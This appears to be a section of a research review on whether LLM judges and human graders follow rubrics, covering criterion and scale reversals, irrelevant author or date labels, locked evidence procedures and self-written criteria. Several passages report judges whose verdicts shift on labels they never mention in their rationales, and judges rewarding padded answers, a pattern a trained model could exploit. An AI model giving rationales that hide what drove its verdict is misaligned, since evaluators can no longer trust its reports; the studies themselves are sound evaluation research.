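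Without the last column, a changed verdict is hard to interpret. A borderline answer may well deserve to pass the original rubric and fail a stricter one, and then the judge that changes its verdict is the one following the rules. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026), however, uses a stricter rubric as one of several disturbances to a panel of LLM judges and treats verdicts that change as less reliable.

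The experimenter also needs to know how often the verdict would have changed without any edit to the rules, which repeat agreement measures. Repeat agreement is easier to measure with LLM judges, since a new conversation contains no trace of the earlier verdict. People remember their earlier verdicts, so experiments on them usually give each version of the rules to a different group and compare the averages.

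### Reversing a criterion

Bagaria and colleagues sampled 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers from two models, Gemma and Llama. Another small model, Mistral-7B, rewrote a criterion for each conversation to reverse its meaning, and the researchers checked the rewritten criteria by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, then decided whether each answer met the original criterion and whether it met the reversed one. It changed its verdict for only 16.8 percent of Gemma's answers and 32.2 percent of Llama's.

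These rates are lower than guessing would produce. If the edit is a true reversal, every answer meets exactly one of the two versions. Suppose the judge is right with probability a on each version and its errors are independent. Its verdict changes when it gets both versions right, with probability a², and also when it gets both wrong, with probability (1 − a)². The expected flip rate is therefore

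a² + (1 − a)² = ½ + 2(a − ½)².

The squared term cannot be negative, so the rate is at least 50 percent. A judge with 90 percent accuracy would change its verdict 82 percent of the time, and one that guessed at random would change it 50 percent of the time.

So either the judge's errors were not independent or many of the edits were not true reversals. A habit of repeating one verdict makes errors dependent. For example, a judge that always answers "not met" is right about one version of every criterion and wrong about the other, and it never changes its verdict. Qwen came fairly close to this. The table compares its verdicts with what we would expect if its verdict on one version had no relation at all to its verdict on the other:

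| Verdicts on the two versions | Gemma's answers | Expected if unrelated | Llama's answers | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not met" both times | 82.4% | 82.3% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| "Met" both times | 0.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| Changed | 16.8% | 17.0% | 32.2% | 32.7% |

The match is very close. A judge that followed the criteria would show a strong negative relation, since meeting one version means failing the other. The counts don't rule out that Qwen followed some criteria and was also lenient toward some answers in general, since the two effects would partly cancel out. But nothing in the counts suggests that it followed them.

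However, the edits may be partly to blame. The true reversal of "advises seeing a doctor" is "does not advise seeing a doctor", but a 7B model could easily write "advises against seeing a doctor" instead. An answer that discusses only diet meets neither the original criterion nor that faulty edit, so a judge would be correct to mark both "not met". The checks by hand should have caught some of these cases, though the mistake is easy to overlook.

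The other half of the experiment makes this explanation more plausible. For 493 criteria, Mistral-7B wrote one answer to satisfy the criterion and one to violate it, and Qwen judged both answers against that criterion. About half of these verdicts were "met", so Qwen had no general bias toward "not met". In the rubric experiment, only 9 percent of its verdicts on Gemma's answers and 19 percent on Llama's were "met". Those answers were not written with the criterion in mind, so many may have left out whatever both versions of the criterion were about.

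Qwen still did badly. Its verdicts changed in the right direction for 37.7 percent of the 493 pairs and in the wrong direction for 17.8 percent. Bagaria and colleagues emphasize the 37.7 percent, but the total, 55.6 percent, is comparable to the rubric experiment's 16.8 and 32.2 percent, because that experiment counted a change in either direction as a success. The full counts give Qwen an accuracy of about 60 percent on these answers. Independent errors at that accuracy would produce a flip rate of 52 percent, so this result looks more like a weak judge making mistakes than one repeating its verdict. Some of Mistral's answers may also have failed to satisfy or violate the criterion as intended.

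Random variation also makes the rubric result harder to interpret. Bagaria and colleagues ran the models at temperature 1 and did not report how often a model gave the same verdict when rerun on the same input. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that verdicts can flip at this setting without any edit, so chance could account for many of the changes that did occur.

A judge may also understand a reversed criterion and still report the wrong verdict. *Agreement Without Alignment* describes a HealthBench criterion that an answer meets only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a test answer made up entirely of follow-up questions. The model correctly explained that the answer should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. Reversing a criterion often adds a "not", so such errors could lower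 the flip rate even for a judge that reasons correctly about the work.

### Predicting verdicts from the rubric's text

Bagaria and colleagues trained classifiers on rubric text alone, and these predicted Qwen's HealthBench verdicts with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 to 0.88. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts, so always predicting the more common verdict would score 0.50. Criteria that Qwen marked as not met tended to be longer and more often contained words such as "fail" and "not".

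A perfect judge's verdicts would also be somewhat predictable from the criteria alone, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Few answers will meet a criterion that requires the exact starting dose of a second-line drug, while most will meet one that requires general medical advice. Bagaria and colleagues ran the reversal experiments because they recognize that such differences in difficulty could explain the association.

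They also write that the problem is not due to limited model capacity. That conclusion goes beyond their evidence, since they tested only one judge, a small model released in 2024.

### Stronger judges and different checklists

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, much stronger judges (Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) changed their verdicts a great deal. Their main task was to grade reports on security problems in simulated cloud systems. The researchers had planted the problems, so they knew that 24 reports were correct and 48 had a flaw, such as a missed finding.

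With six handwritten checks for each system, Sonnet passed 95.8 percent of the correct reports. With twelve checks written by Opus, it passed 4.2 percent of the same reports. Sonnet followed Opus's rubric faithfully, but the verdicts were unfair because most of the checks that correct reports failed covered things the task had never required, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Changing the judge made much less difference. The three models passed 95.8 to 100 percent of correct reports under the handwritten checks and 0 to 4.2 percent under Opus's.

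Sonnet also passed 4.2 percent of the correct reports when it read the twelve checks as a paragraph and gave one overall verdict. The content of the checks therefore affected the judge's own decision, and the change did not come only from the rule that a report had to pass every check.

Removing checks also had the expected effect. Sonnet failed every flawed report when given all six handwritten checks, 74 percent when given four, and 52 percent when given two, while passing the same share of correct reports throughout. When asked only for a verdict, with no checks, Sonnet passed every report that had missed a finding, and Opus passed 75 percent of them. These judges evidently needed the rubric in order to treat completeness as a requirement.

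Sonnet followed its rubric less strictly on a different task, which was to judge whether answers were faithful to their sources using ten general checks. It passed 41 percent of the answers that human annotators considered faithful when any failed check meant failure, and 75 percent when it read the same checks as a paragraph. With the paragraph, it apparently overlooked borderline inferences in otherwise faithful answers, as the annotators had. On a strict reading, the paragraph constrained the verdicts less, but those verdicts agreed better with the annotators' judgments.

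This is good evidence that Qwen's results don't extend to LLM judges in general, but it doesn't directly rebut them, because the researchers did not reverse any criteria. A judge could do well on "does the report recommend disabling anonymous access?" and still make mistakes when the criterion requires that the report not recommend it.

### Tracing a verdict to checklist items

When a single failed check is enough to fail a report, an experimenter can use the judge's existing answers to calculate how removing any check would affect the verdict. But removing only one check at a time is misleading if a report fails two checks. Removing either one would leave the verdict unchanged, so neither would seem to matter.

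*Rubrics Carry the Standard* solves this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a group. If the checks are added to an empty rubric in random order, the verdict turns to "fail" at the first failed check, and each failed check is equally likely to come first. When a report fails k checks, each of them therefore gets 1/k of the credit for the verdict, and the other checks get none.

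The paper illustrates this with four checks, A to D, and five outputs, three flawed and two correct. Among the flawed outputs, R1 fails only A, R2 fails A and B, and R3 fails B, C and D. Of the correct outputs, R4 fails D and the other passes every check.

| Check | Credit for failing flawed work | Blame for failing correct work | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 | 0 | R1 wrongly passes |
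| B | 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83 | 0 | None |
| C | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0 | None |
| D | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1 | R4 rightly passes |

In a larger set of 108 security reports, 36 of them correct, the handwritten checks failed only one correct report. A first draft written by Opus failed 34.

The calculation assumes that a judge's answer to one check does not depend on the other checks in the list. Smaller judges often violated this assumption in the study of rubric interference, but it mostly held here. Putting the same check in a shorter or longer list changed 2.1 to 3.5 percent of answers, about as many as changed when the judge was asked again with the same list.

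Attribution also begins after the judge has answered the checks, and it cannot explain those answers. If a judge answered "no" to every check out of dislike for the report, the method would divide credit for the verdict equally among the checks, even though the dislike caused the verdict.

### Turning the scale upside down

Renumbering a scale separates a score's meaning from its number. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave seven LLM judges a normal rubric, in which the highest number meant excellent, and a reversed one, in which 1 meant excellent. On five-point scales, they converted each reversed score by subtracting it from 6, so a 2 became a 4. If a judge follows the descriptions, its converted score should match its score on the normal rubric.

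The judges ran at temperature 0, which should minimize random variation, but they still did not always repeat themselves. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the normal rubric twice and used the agreement between those runs as a baseline. The deficit is this repeat agreement minus the agreement between the normal and reversed rubrics. For five of the judges on SummEval, a collection of news summaries, the results were:

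| Judge | Normal rubric twice | Normal and reversed | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.249 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.782 | 0.705 | 0.077 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.027 |

(Rounding explains why one deficit is off by 0.001.)

Gemma-4-31B and gpt-5.4 look about equally good in the middle column. But Gemma almost always repeated its scores when the rubric was unchanged, so the reversal must have caused most of its disagreements. Most of gpt-5.4's disagreements would probably have occurred without the reversal.

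Kim and colleagues allowed a margin of 0.02 for ordinary noise. Across five benchmarks, the deficit exceeded that margin in 30 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and in 25 of those 30 the confidence interval lay entirely above zero. Larger models were not reliably better. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 had a larger deficit than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks.

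Even so, the judges mostly followed the reversed descriptions. A judge that ignored them and kept giving its usual numbers would agree with itself only when it gave a 3, the one score that means the same on both scales. The observed agreement of 0.65 to 0.82 is probably far higher than such a judge would reach. The measure also counts a change from 4 to 3 as heavily as one from 5 to 1, so many of the disagreements may be small. The numbers seem to influence these judges' scores without determining them, and a person used to five-star reviews might also have trouble with a reversed scale.

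The pull was usually weakest when the judge could check the work against something specific. For six of the seven judges on SummEval, the deficit was smallest for consistency, which only requires comparing a summary with its article, and largest for either coherence or relevance. For the seventh, gpt-5.4, it was largest for consistency. Kim and colleagues tentatively suggest that judges rely more on the number when they have to construct the standard themselves. They are tentative because safety was among the most affected qualities on another benchmark, even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

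Averaging the normal and reversed scores improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, but averaging any two scores reduces noise. The mixed average did not clearly beat both the average of two normal scores and the average of two reversed scores in any of 20 settings. Averaging makes the choice of direction matter less, but it doesn't make the judge follow the descriptions any better.

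### Clearer, longer and shorter rubrics

Most people who edit a rubric want to improve it, not reverse its meaning. They usually evaluate the edit by whether the judge agrees more with human graders. This measure is useful, but it can hide how the edit affects individual verdicts. If half the changed verdicts move closer to the human scores and half move further away, agreement stays the same.

*Agreement Without Alignment* tested the effect of clarifying a rubric, using five judges from three companies. The judges first scored some items on every clause of the rubric. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the clauses on which they disagreed most. On SummEval, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rewriting the same number of other clauses left agreement at 0.572, so the gain depended on which clauses were rewritten.

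The judges therefore responded to the new wording, but their rank correlation with human experts barely changed, going from 0.501 to 0.494. The editor didn't know how the experts had understood ambiguous clauses, so a clarification could make all five judges adopt a meaning the experts had not used. On the two other datasets, of medical conversations and casual dialogues, clarification had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

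Adding examples to a rubric can convey what the human graders meant. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, added context and three scored examples to rubrics for student essays and asked about each criterion separately. For word choice on one essay task, these changes raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores from 0.439 to 0.554. But Llama-3.1-70B's correlation on the same criterion was 0.547 when it scored the criteria separately with the original text, and only 0.507 with the context and examples added.

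Huynh and colleagues also compared holistic and analytic rubrics whose criteria differed. One analytic rubric, for example, scored conventions such as spelling and punctuation, while the holistic instructions were to disregard them. GPT-4o nonetheless ranked the essays similarly under both types, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.88, compared with 0.59 to 0.68 for human raters.

The researchers see this as a sign that the model has a consistent understanding of essay quality. It could also mean that the differences between the rubrics had too little effect on GPT-4o's grading. The human figures don't show which explanation is right, because different people used each rubric and would have disagreed somewhat even if they had used the same one. The method also ranked one essay above another only if it did at least as well on every analytic criterion. It therefore reveals little about essays with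 good ideas and bad spelling, which are the ones the two rubrics should rank differently.

Shortening a rubric often makes little difference. Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, had four models score 12,100 essays by learners of English with the official 375-word rubric, with a 78-word summary of it, and with no rubric. Three of the models agreed with experts almost equally well with either rubric, and less well with none. A judge that responds to its rubric should behave this way, since the summary keeps the main requirements.

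The fourth model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, gave higher scores as the rubric became more detailed, and its agreement with experts fell. The rubric influenced it, but not in the intended direction. The other three models' scores may also have changed more than the results show, because Yoshida reduced every score to low, medium or high. An essay whose score dropped from 5 to 4 still counted as high.

### Judges in court

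Some of the best evidence on how people respond to changed rules comes from law. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international tribunal. They randomly varied a weak precedent, which judges are supposed to consider, and the defendant's characteristics, which were legally irrelevant.

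Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. It had no detectable effect, while the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. Few, if any, studies of human graders show rationalization more clearly.

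The finding about the precedent is less secure. With about 16 judges for each version, the margin of error on its effect would be roughly 35 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The precedent was also weak, and a judge may reasonably decide not to follow a weak precedent, so the edit to the rules did not strictly require a different verdict, as a true reversal of a criterion would.

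A larger study makes chance a less likely explanation. For *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) recruited 299 judges from seven countries, including France, India and the United States. They varied whether the precedent went against, favored or strongly favored the defendant. The precedent's effect was still barely detectable.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compares how 31 federal judges and 91 students at elite US law schools decided the same case. The precedent influenced the students and the sympathetic defendant did not, the reverse of what happened with the judges. The two groups also consulted the documents differently. Sahan suggested that essay raters rely less on written criteria as they gain experience, and something similar may happen to lawyers. But judges differ from students in more than experience, and students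 may have treated the task like a law school exam, where they would expect marks for applying precedent.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the appeal to GPT-4o, and its decisions followed the same pattern as the students'. The precedent strongly affected them, while sympathy for the defendant did not. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the human judges, but none worked. On this case, it responded more to the legal rule than the judges did, and less to sympathy, which was legally irrelevant.

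This is only one case, and the rule was unusually easy to apply because the briefs concentrated on a single, simple legal issue. Whether GPT-4o decided better than the judges is also debatable. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran argue that AI should support human judges rather than replicate them, because human judgment has a value of its own. Their argument resembles Sadler's defense of expert graders who go beyond the list, but it is less convincing here because something the judges were legally required to ignore influenced their decisions, and they left it out of their reasons.

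## Experiments that change features the criteria do not mention

An experimenter can also keep the rubric fixed and change only a detail that should not affect the verdict. For example, the experimenter might add spelling errors to an essay that graders are supposed to mark only for content, or tell an LLM judge that an expert wrote one of two answers. Unlike the answer reversals in Bagaria and colleagues' study, these changes leave the substance of the work alone.

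The experimenter can then check whether the rationale mentions the cue. A student can object if the grader writes that they took off a point for spelling and the rubric does not cover it, but nobody can detect the problem from a single score sheet if the grader blames the argument instead. The US federal judges who decided partly by the defendant's characteristics also left those characteristics out of their stated reasons.

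### Rewritten essays

Freedman's influential 1979 experiment used essays that researchers had rewritten to be stronger or weaker in content, organization, sentence structure and mechanics. Twelve raters gave holistic scores to 96 essays. *Professors' Ratings of Language Use and Rhetorical Organizations in ESL Compositions* (Mendelsohn and Cumming, 1987) reports that content and organization influenced the scores most. The effects of mechanics and sentence structure depended on how well organized the essay was. Holistic scoring usually lets raters count all four qualities, so none of them was clearly outside the criteria.

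Mendelsohn and Cumming used a similar design with 26 professors of engineering, English literature and English as a second language. The professors ranked eight essays with similar content but different combinations of good and bad language and organization. About six months later they ranked the essays again, after the researchers had improved the organization of one and damaged that of another. The improved essay moved up about one place and the damaged one moved down about one.

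The professors had no rubric, but the researchers asked them which criteria they had used. Of the 21 whose answers clearly put language or organization first, about two-thirds had ranked the essays accordingly. Even this modest share may overstate how closely they followed their criteria, because they answered after the first ranking and could have inferred their priorities from it.

Telling graders to disregard a feature gives a clearer test. *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing* (Rezaei and Lovorn, 2010) cites a 1966 study by Scannell and Marshall in which spelling, grammar and punctuation errors lowered essay scores even when graders were told to mark content alone. In a more recent experiment, 51 trainee teachers scored four essays by learners of English in which researchers had varied the number of spelling errors. More errors lowered the teachers' judgments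 of most aspects of the text, which is good evidence of a halo effect.

### A rubric and a badly spelled answer

Rezaei and Lovorn tested whether a rubric would stop markers from rewarding polish over content. They prepared two essays on globalization and presented each as the work of a graduate student. One came from professional writers and read well, but it did not fully answer the question and cited no sources. The other answered every part and cited sources, but the researchers had put 20 spelling and grammar errors in it. Education students, most of them new teachers, and business students each marked one of the essays, first without a rubric and then with one. The average marks out of 100 were:

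| | Education, no rubric | Education, rubric | Business, no rubric | Business, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished essay | 79.6 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 58.4 |
| Full answer with errors | 72.8 | 58.5 | 73.1 | 59.2 |
| Polished essay's lead | 6.8 | 9.5 | −5.3 | −0.8 |

The polished essay's score rose relative to the other essay's by 2.7 points among education students and 4.5 among business students. If the rubric had directed attention to content, the polished essay's relative score should have fallen.

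Some of that gain was legitimate, because mechanics was a criterion worth 10 of the 100 points, and the polished essay averaged 7.0 on it against 4.5 for the other. But the polished essay also scored higher on organization, on understanding of the material, and even on answering the question, where it averaged 18.2 out of 25 against 16.1.

The most striking scores are for sources, where the polished essay averaged 8.7 out of 15 with no citations, almost as much as the 9.3 for the essay with a reference list. The criterion covered "support" as well as citations, so markers could have given the polished essay some credit for its supporting detail, but more than half marks seems generous. At least one sheet also has a score of 22 out of 15, which suggests some people marked or recorded scores carelessly.

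When Rezaei and Lovorn asked markers to justify their marks, several said that a student who had not bothered to check the spelling deserved a poor grade. Unlike the federal judges, these markers seem to have thought their reason was respectable, and the rubric partly supported them.

However, the experiment has serious weaknesses. The essay with errors also jumps between topics, so its lower score for organization may be fair. A better design would have had other people mark the same essay with its 20 errors corrected. The markers also had no training with the rubric. They always used it second, and all four averages fell by 9 to 14 points, so they may have become stricter on a second reading.

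The numbers are also inconsistent. The criterion scores come from 287 sheets for the polished essay, but the two groups that marked it had only 156 members. Pooling the group averages in the table gives the polished essay a lead of about 4 points with the rubric, while the criterion scores give it a lead of 9. The unexplained sheets therefore account for more than half of the 9-point lead.

### Labels that LLM judges don't mention

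*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports early tests in which most LLM judges favored the answer that came first. The judges always called two identical answers a tie, but adding a repetitive list to one answer could make them prefer that answer.

Labels allow a cleaner test because an experimenter can swap them without changing either answer. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The prompt gave each text an invented label, such as a date of 1950 or 2025. The model chose the better text in each pair and briefly explained why.

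GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 72 percent of the time when that answer was labeled with the newer date and 42 percent when it was labeled with the older one, a shift of 30 points. It also shifted by 18 points toward answers labeled as coming from an expert rather than an unknown source. Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its rationales.

A later study, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, covers six judges and adds labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. GPT-4o's shifts for the date labels are identical in the two studies, so the second probably reuses those results. Some of the larger and more unusual results were:

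| Judge | Texts | Labels | Shift in points | Rationales mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Factual answers | New or old | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | New or old | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Factual answers | New or old | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | New or old | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Educated or uneducated author | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | Black or white author | 3 | 46% |

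The title is somewhat exaggerated, since Gemma and Qwen often mentioned labels when judging factual answers. But a mention is not good evidence that the label influenced the verdict. Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in nearly half of its rationales for factual answers, although swapping the ethnicity labels hardly changed how often it chose the first answer. It may sometimes have used the label just to identify an answer.

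The shifts are net figures, so they can understate how many verdicts changed. If 35 of 100 verdicts move toward the newer answer and 5 move away, the shift is 30 points but 40 verdicts have changed. Small shifts are also unreliable with only 100 pairs. GPT-4o favored factual answers with a human label over those with an LLM label by 4 points in the first study and 6 in the second. Even if every changed verdict went the same way, a shift of 4 or 5 pairs could easily be due to chance. The claim that judges rank human authors above LLMs and LLMs above unknown sources is therefore less certain than the larger effects of dates and education.

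Some of these labels may provide evidence of quality. For factual answers, the prompt asked judges to consider correctness and clarity. An expert's answer is more likely to be correct, and an answer from 1950 may be out of date. A judge that cannot check the facts could reasonably give such labels a little weight, though it should then report doing so. This justification is much weaker for stories, where Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts shifted by 71 points with the date.

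Most rationales did not mention the date, which could have happened in two ways. A judge might choose the newer answer because of its date and then look for a more respectable reason, such as clarity, which would be rationalization. Or the date might make the newer answer seem clearer, which would be a halo effect. In that case, "it is clearer" would accurately describe the basis for the verdict but omit what had distorted it. The students who disliked the cold instructor's accent may have been affected in the same way. The prompt also asked only for a brief explanation of why the chosen text was better. If it had asked what influenced the choice, more rationales might have mentioned the date.

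Judges can be more open about features that look like good reasons. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that LLM judges openly favored answers with citations, even fake ones. Being told that an answer had been refined also influenced them, but their reasoning did not mention this. Reading a judge's rationale may therefore reveal the influence of fake citations but not the influence of being told that an answer was refined.

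In the later study by Marioriyad and colleagues, labels caused average shifts of about 23 points for stories and 18 for factual answers. Judges mentioned the labels in 2 percent of their rationales for stories and 10 percent for factual answers. Perhaps judges rely more on labels when they have little other evidence. Similarly, human raters in a 1979 experiment who expected a student to do well gave higher grades to essays with identical content, especially when the handwriting was hard to read. However, GPT-4o's preference for newer texts was stronger for factual answers, so the pattern does not hold for every judge and label. The models tested are older than the strongest current ones, which may respond to labels differently.

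### Quoting evidence before scoring

A cue might have less influence if the judge had to write down its evidence before stating a preference. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this by having five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters compare pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, the same LLM had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so the judge had no good reason to prefer either one.

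Labels attributed one summary to an LLM and the other to older software that extracts sentences from a document. The researchers compared verdicts without labels, with "true" labels, with the labels reversed, and with placebo labels that sounded credible but were uninformative. When an LLM had written both summaries, even the "true" labels were wrong about one of them. In another condition, the judge gave a verdict with false labels and could then revise it after a correction.

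There were three judging procedures. In the direct procedure, the judge chose a summary or declared a tie, with a short explanation. The criteria-guided procedure added an instruction to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the locked procedure, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations, and gave no verdict. It then used only those notes to score each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion, and the totals decided the verdict. The ranges across the five judges were:

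| | Direct | Criteria-guided | Locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts changed after the correction | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Ties without labels | 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Ties with false labels | 0% | 7–21% | 82–92% |

Listing the criteria barely reduced the number of revisions. But this is a weak test of criteria, because the judges may not have worked through them. Tapwal and colleagues say the criteria-guided procedure requires notes and scores before the verdict, but the prompt they print includes neither requirement, and its output format puts the verdict before the explanation.

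Without labels, the list did lead judges to recognize most of the pairs as ties. Most of those ties disappeared when labels were added. For Gemma-2-9B, the tie rate fell from 84 percent to 21 percent, whether the labels were true or false.

### Whether the judges followed the labels

Tapwal and colleagues measure label-following by comparing a judge's verdicts with and without labels. Their score is the share of the movement that goes toward the summary the labels favor. Direct verdicts scored 1.00 under true labels and about 0 under false ones. This may look as if the judges followed correct labels and resisted incorrect ones, but they had no way to tell which labels were correct. The underlying choices suggest a different explanation:

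| Judge, direct verdict | Chose summary 1 without labels | With true labels | With false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 75% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 100% |

The judges moved toward summary 1 both when true labels favored it and when false labels favored summary 2. This movement therefore scored 1.00 with true labels and 0 with false ones. Reversing the labels reduced the choice of summary 1 by 20 points for Gemma and 10 for Llama, and had no effect on the other three judges. In the criteria-guided procedure, reversing them never changed the choice by more than about 2 points.

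So the presence of labels had a large effect, but their content mattered little. Perhaps the labels led judges to expect a difference between the summaries, and the judges then chose summary 1 by default. The placebo results mostly fit this idea, although Qwen strongly preferred summary 2 there. The default itself is hard to explain. The obvious cause would be a preference for the first position, but Tapwal and colleagues say they randomized the order of the summaries.

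Mistral and Zephyr always chose summary 1 in the direct procedure, whether they saw true or false labels. Yet when true labels later replaced the false ones, they changed 76 and 82 percent of their verdicts. If they had been following the labels, their verdicts after the correction should have matched the ones they gave when they saw true labels from the start. They may instead have treated the correction as a sign that their first answer was wrong. An experimenter could test this by asking for a second verdict without changing the labels, or after correcting an unrelated detail.

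The study's measurements of the explanations are also hard to interpret. When a verdict stayed the same, the distance between the explanations given with and without labels was 0.75 to 0.81. On this scale, 0 means the same direction in a numerical representation of meaning, 0.5 means no relation, and 1 means opposite directions. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should not normally be further apart than unrelated texts. The distances in the study's padding tests were 0.08 to 0.28, which is more plausible, so the larger figures may come from a different calculation.

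### Ties and the benefit of locking

The locked procedure has a low revision rate partly because it declares many ties. A judge that always declared a tie would be perfectly stable but useless. Most of the ties were probably correct, since two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. But correct ties on equivalent summaries don't show that the judge can still recognize the better summary when there is one.

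Tapwal and colleagues compared LLM summaries with summaries from the older software, and the judges chose the LLM's at least 97 percent of the time. There were no ties, so these were probably direct verdicts. They do not report whether locked judges also preferred the better summaries. This omission is important because Chen and colleagues found that judges can ignore harmless edits and still miss meaningful ones.

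The ties also make the revision rates harder to compare. With false labels, Llama chose a winner under the locked procedure in about 8 percent of comparisons, and it revised 5 percent of all verdicts after the correction. If these figures describe the same pairs, more than half of its preferences could have changed. Gemma revised 22 percent of its verdicts but had chosen a winner in 8 percent of comparisons, so many of its ties must have become preferences.

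The study reports no confidence intervals. If each rate comes from 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is only about 3 percentage points, and chance cannot explain the difference between the locked procedure and the others. But the locked procedure also adds quotations, separate scores, a formula and a second step, and any of these might matter more than the lock. For example, totals from a 0-to-5 scale can easily be equal for similar summaries, so scoring each criterion separately might produce many ties even if the judge could revise its notes.

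Even with locking, the labels could also affect which quotations the judge selects as evidence, because they appear beside the summaries in the printed prompt. Someone who wants to stop a source label from affecting the verdict can remove it.

Length and tone are harder to remove, and locking looks more useful for them. Padding one summary with redundant text moved direct verdicts toward it by 4 to 11 percentage points and criteria-guided verdicts by 9 to 14. Locked verdicts moved by no more than 2 points. Making one summary sound more confident had similar effects.

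However, conciseness was one of the four criteria in the criteria-guided procedure, so padding a summary with redundant text should have counted against it. The judges rewarded it instead, and a model trained on such verdicts could learn to pad its answers. The locked judges mostly avoided this mistake, but the reported shift counts only movement toward the padded summary, so it doesn't show whether they marked the padding down.

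## Tests of AI judges that write their own criteria

Developers can have an LLM judge write its own rubric instead of giving it one. The judge reads the task, writes criteria, compares the candidate answers with them and gives a verdict. This is much cheaper than paying experts to write a rubric for every task. Many of these judges serve as reward models, which predict which answers people would prefer and supply the training signal for other models.

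Some of these judges write their criteria from the task alone. Others read the answers first, so they may choose criteria that favor an answer they already prefer, much as the criteria for police chief shifted to match the male applicant's credentials. But the answers may also reveal problems the judge would not have anticipated, like the hashtags in the EvalGen study.

### Writing criteria before reading the answers

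*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a task-only procedure as a baseline for its own method. The procedure calls the same model twice. In the first call, the model receives only the user's request and is told not to answer it. It identifies the type of task, the form the answer should take and any stated constraints. Next it sketches what a strong answer would cover and where answers are likely to go wrong. Then it writes four to seven criteria as questions that a judge can check one at a time. Each criterion must come from a stated or implied requirement or a likely mistake.

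In the second call, the model receives the request, the criteria and two answers. For each criterion, it marks each answer as pass or fail and selects the better answer. It then selects an overall winner.

The criteria are set before the verdict, but the verdict can still depart from them because the model picks the winner itself instead of using a formula. In one comparison of two Python answers using human-written criteria, the model found a tie on the first six criteria and a slight advantage for answer A on the seventh, but chose answer B.

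### Writing criteria after reading the answers

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, derive criteria by comparing two answers. To make training examples, they start with pairs of answers for which people's preference is known. A large model examines each answer and must quote the part of the request that sets a requirement and the part of the answer that meets or breaks it. It then compares its notes on the preferred and rejected answers and writes a few criteria that explain the difference. An LLM judges the pair using these criteria, and the researchers keep the criteria only if the verdict matches the known preference.

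A smaller model learns from these examples to write criteria for new pairs of answers. Its input includes both answers but not which one people preferred. In one case, the user wanted an executive summary of a company's website. One answer was a short paragraph, and the other was a long report with headings that broke off mid-sentence. The model wrote one rule against summaries that are cut off mid-sentence and another against headings or bullet points nobody requested. The judge then chose the short paragraph.

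The model was right to choose the short answer, but its rules are practically a list of the longer answer's faults. Hardly anyone who had read only the request would have thought to write a rule about unfinished sentences. The model may have found the faults first and written rules about them, or it may have chosen the short answer for some other reason and then looked for faults in the long one.

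The filter on the training examples does not rule out irrelevant criteria either. If a judge ignored the criteria and picked the right answer for 75 percent of pairs, 75 percent of the lists would pass, whatever they contained. *CDRRM* takes its training pairs from *OpenRubrics* (2025), which also keeps only criteria that agree with the known preference. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) has a similar check but tries to refine criteria that fail it.

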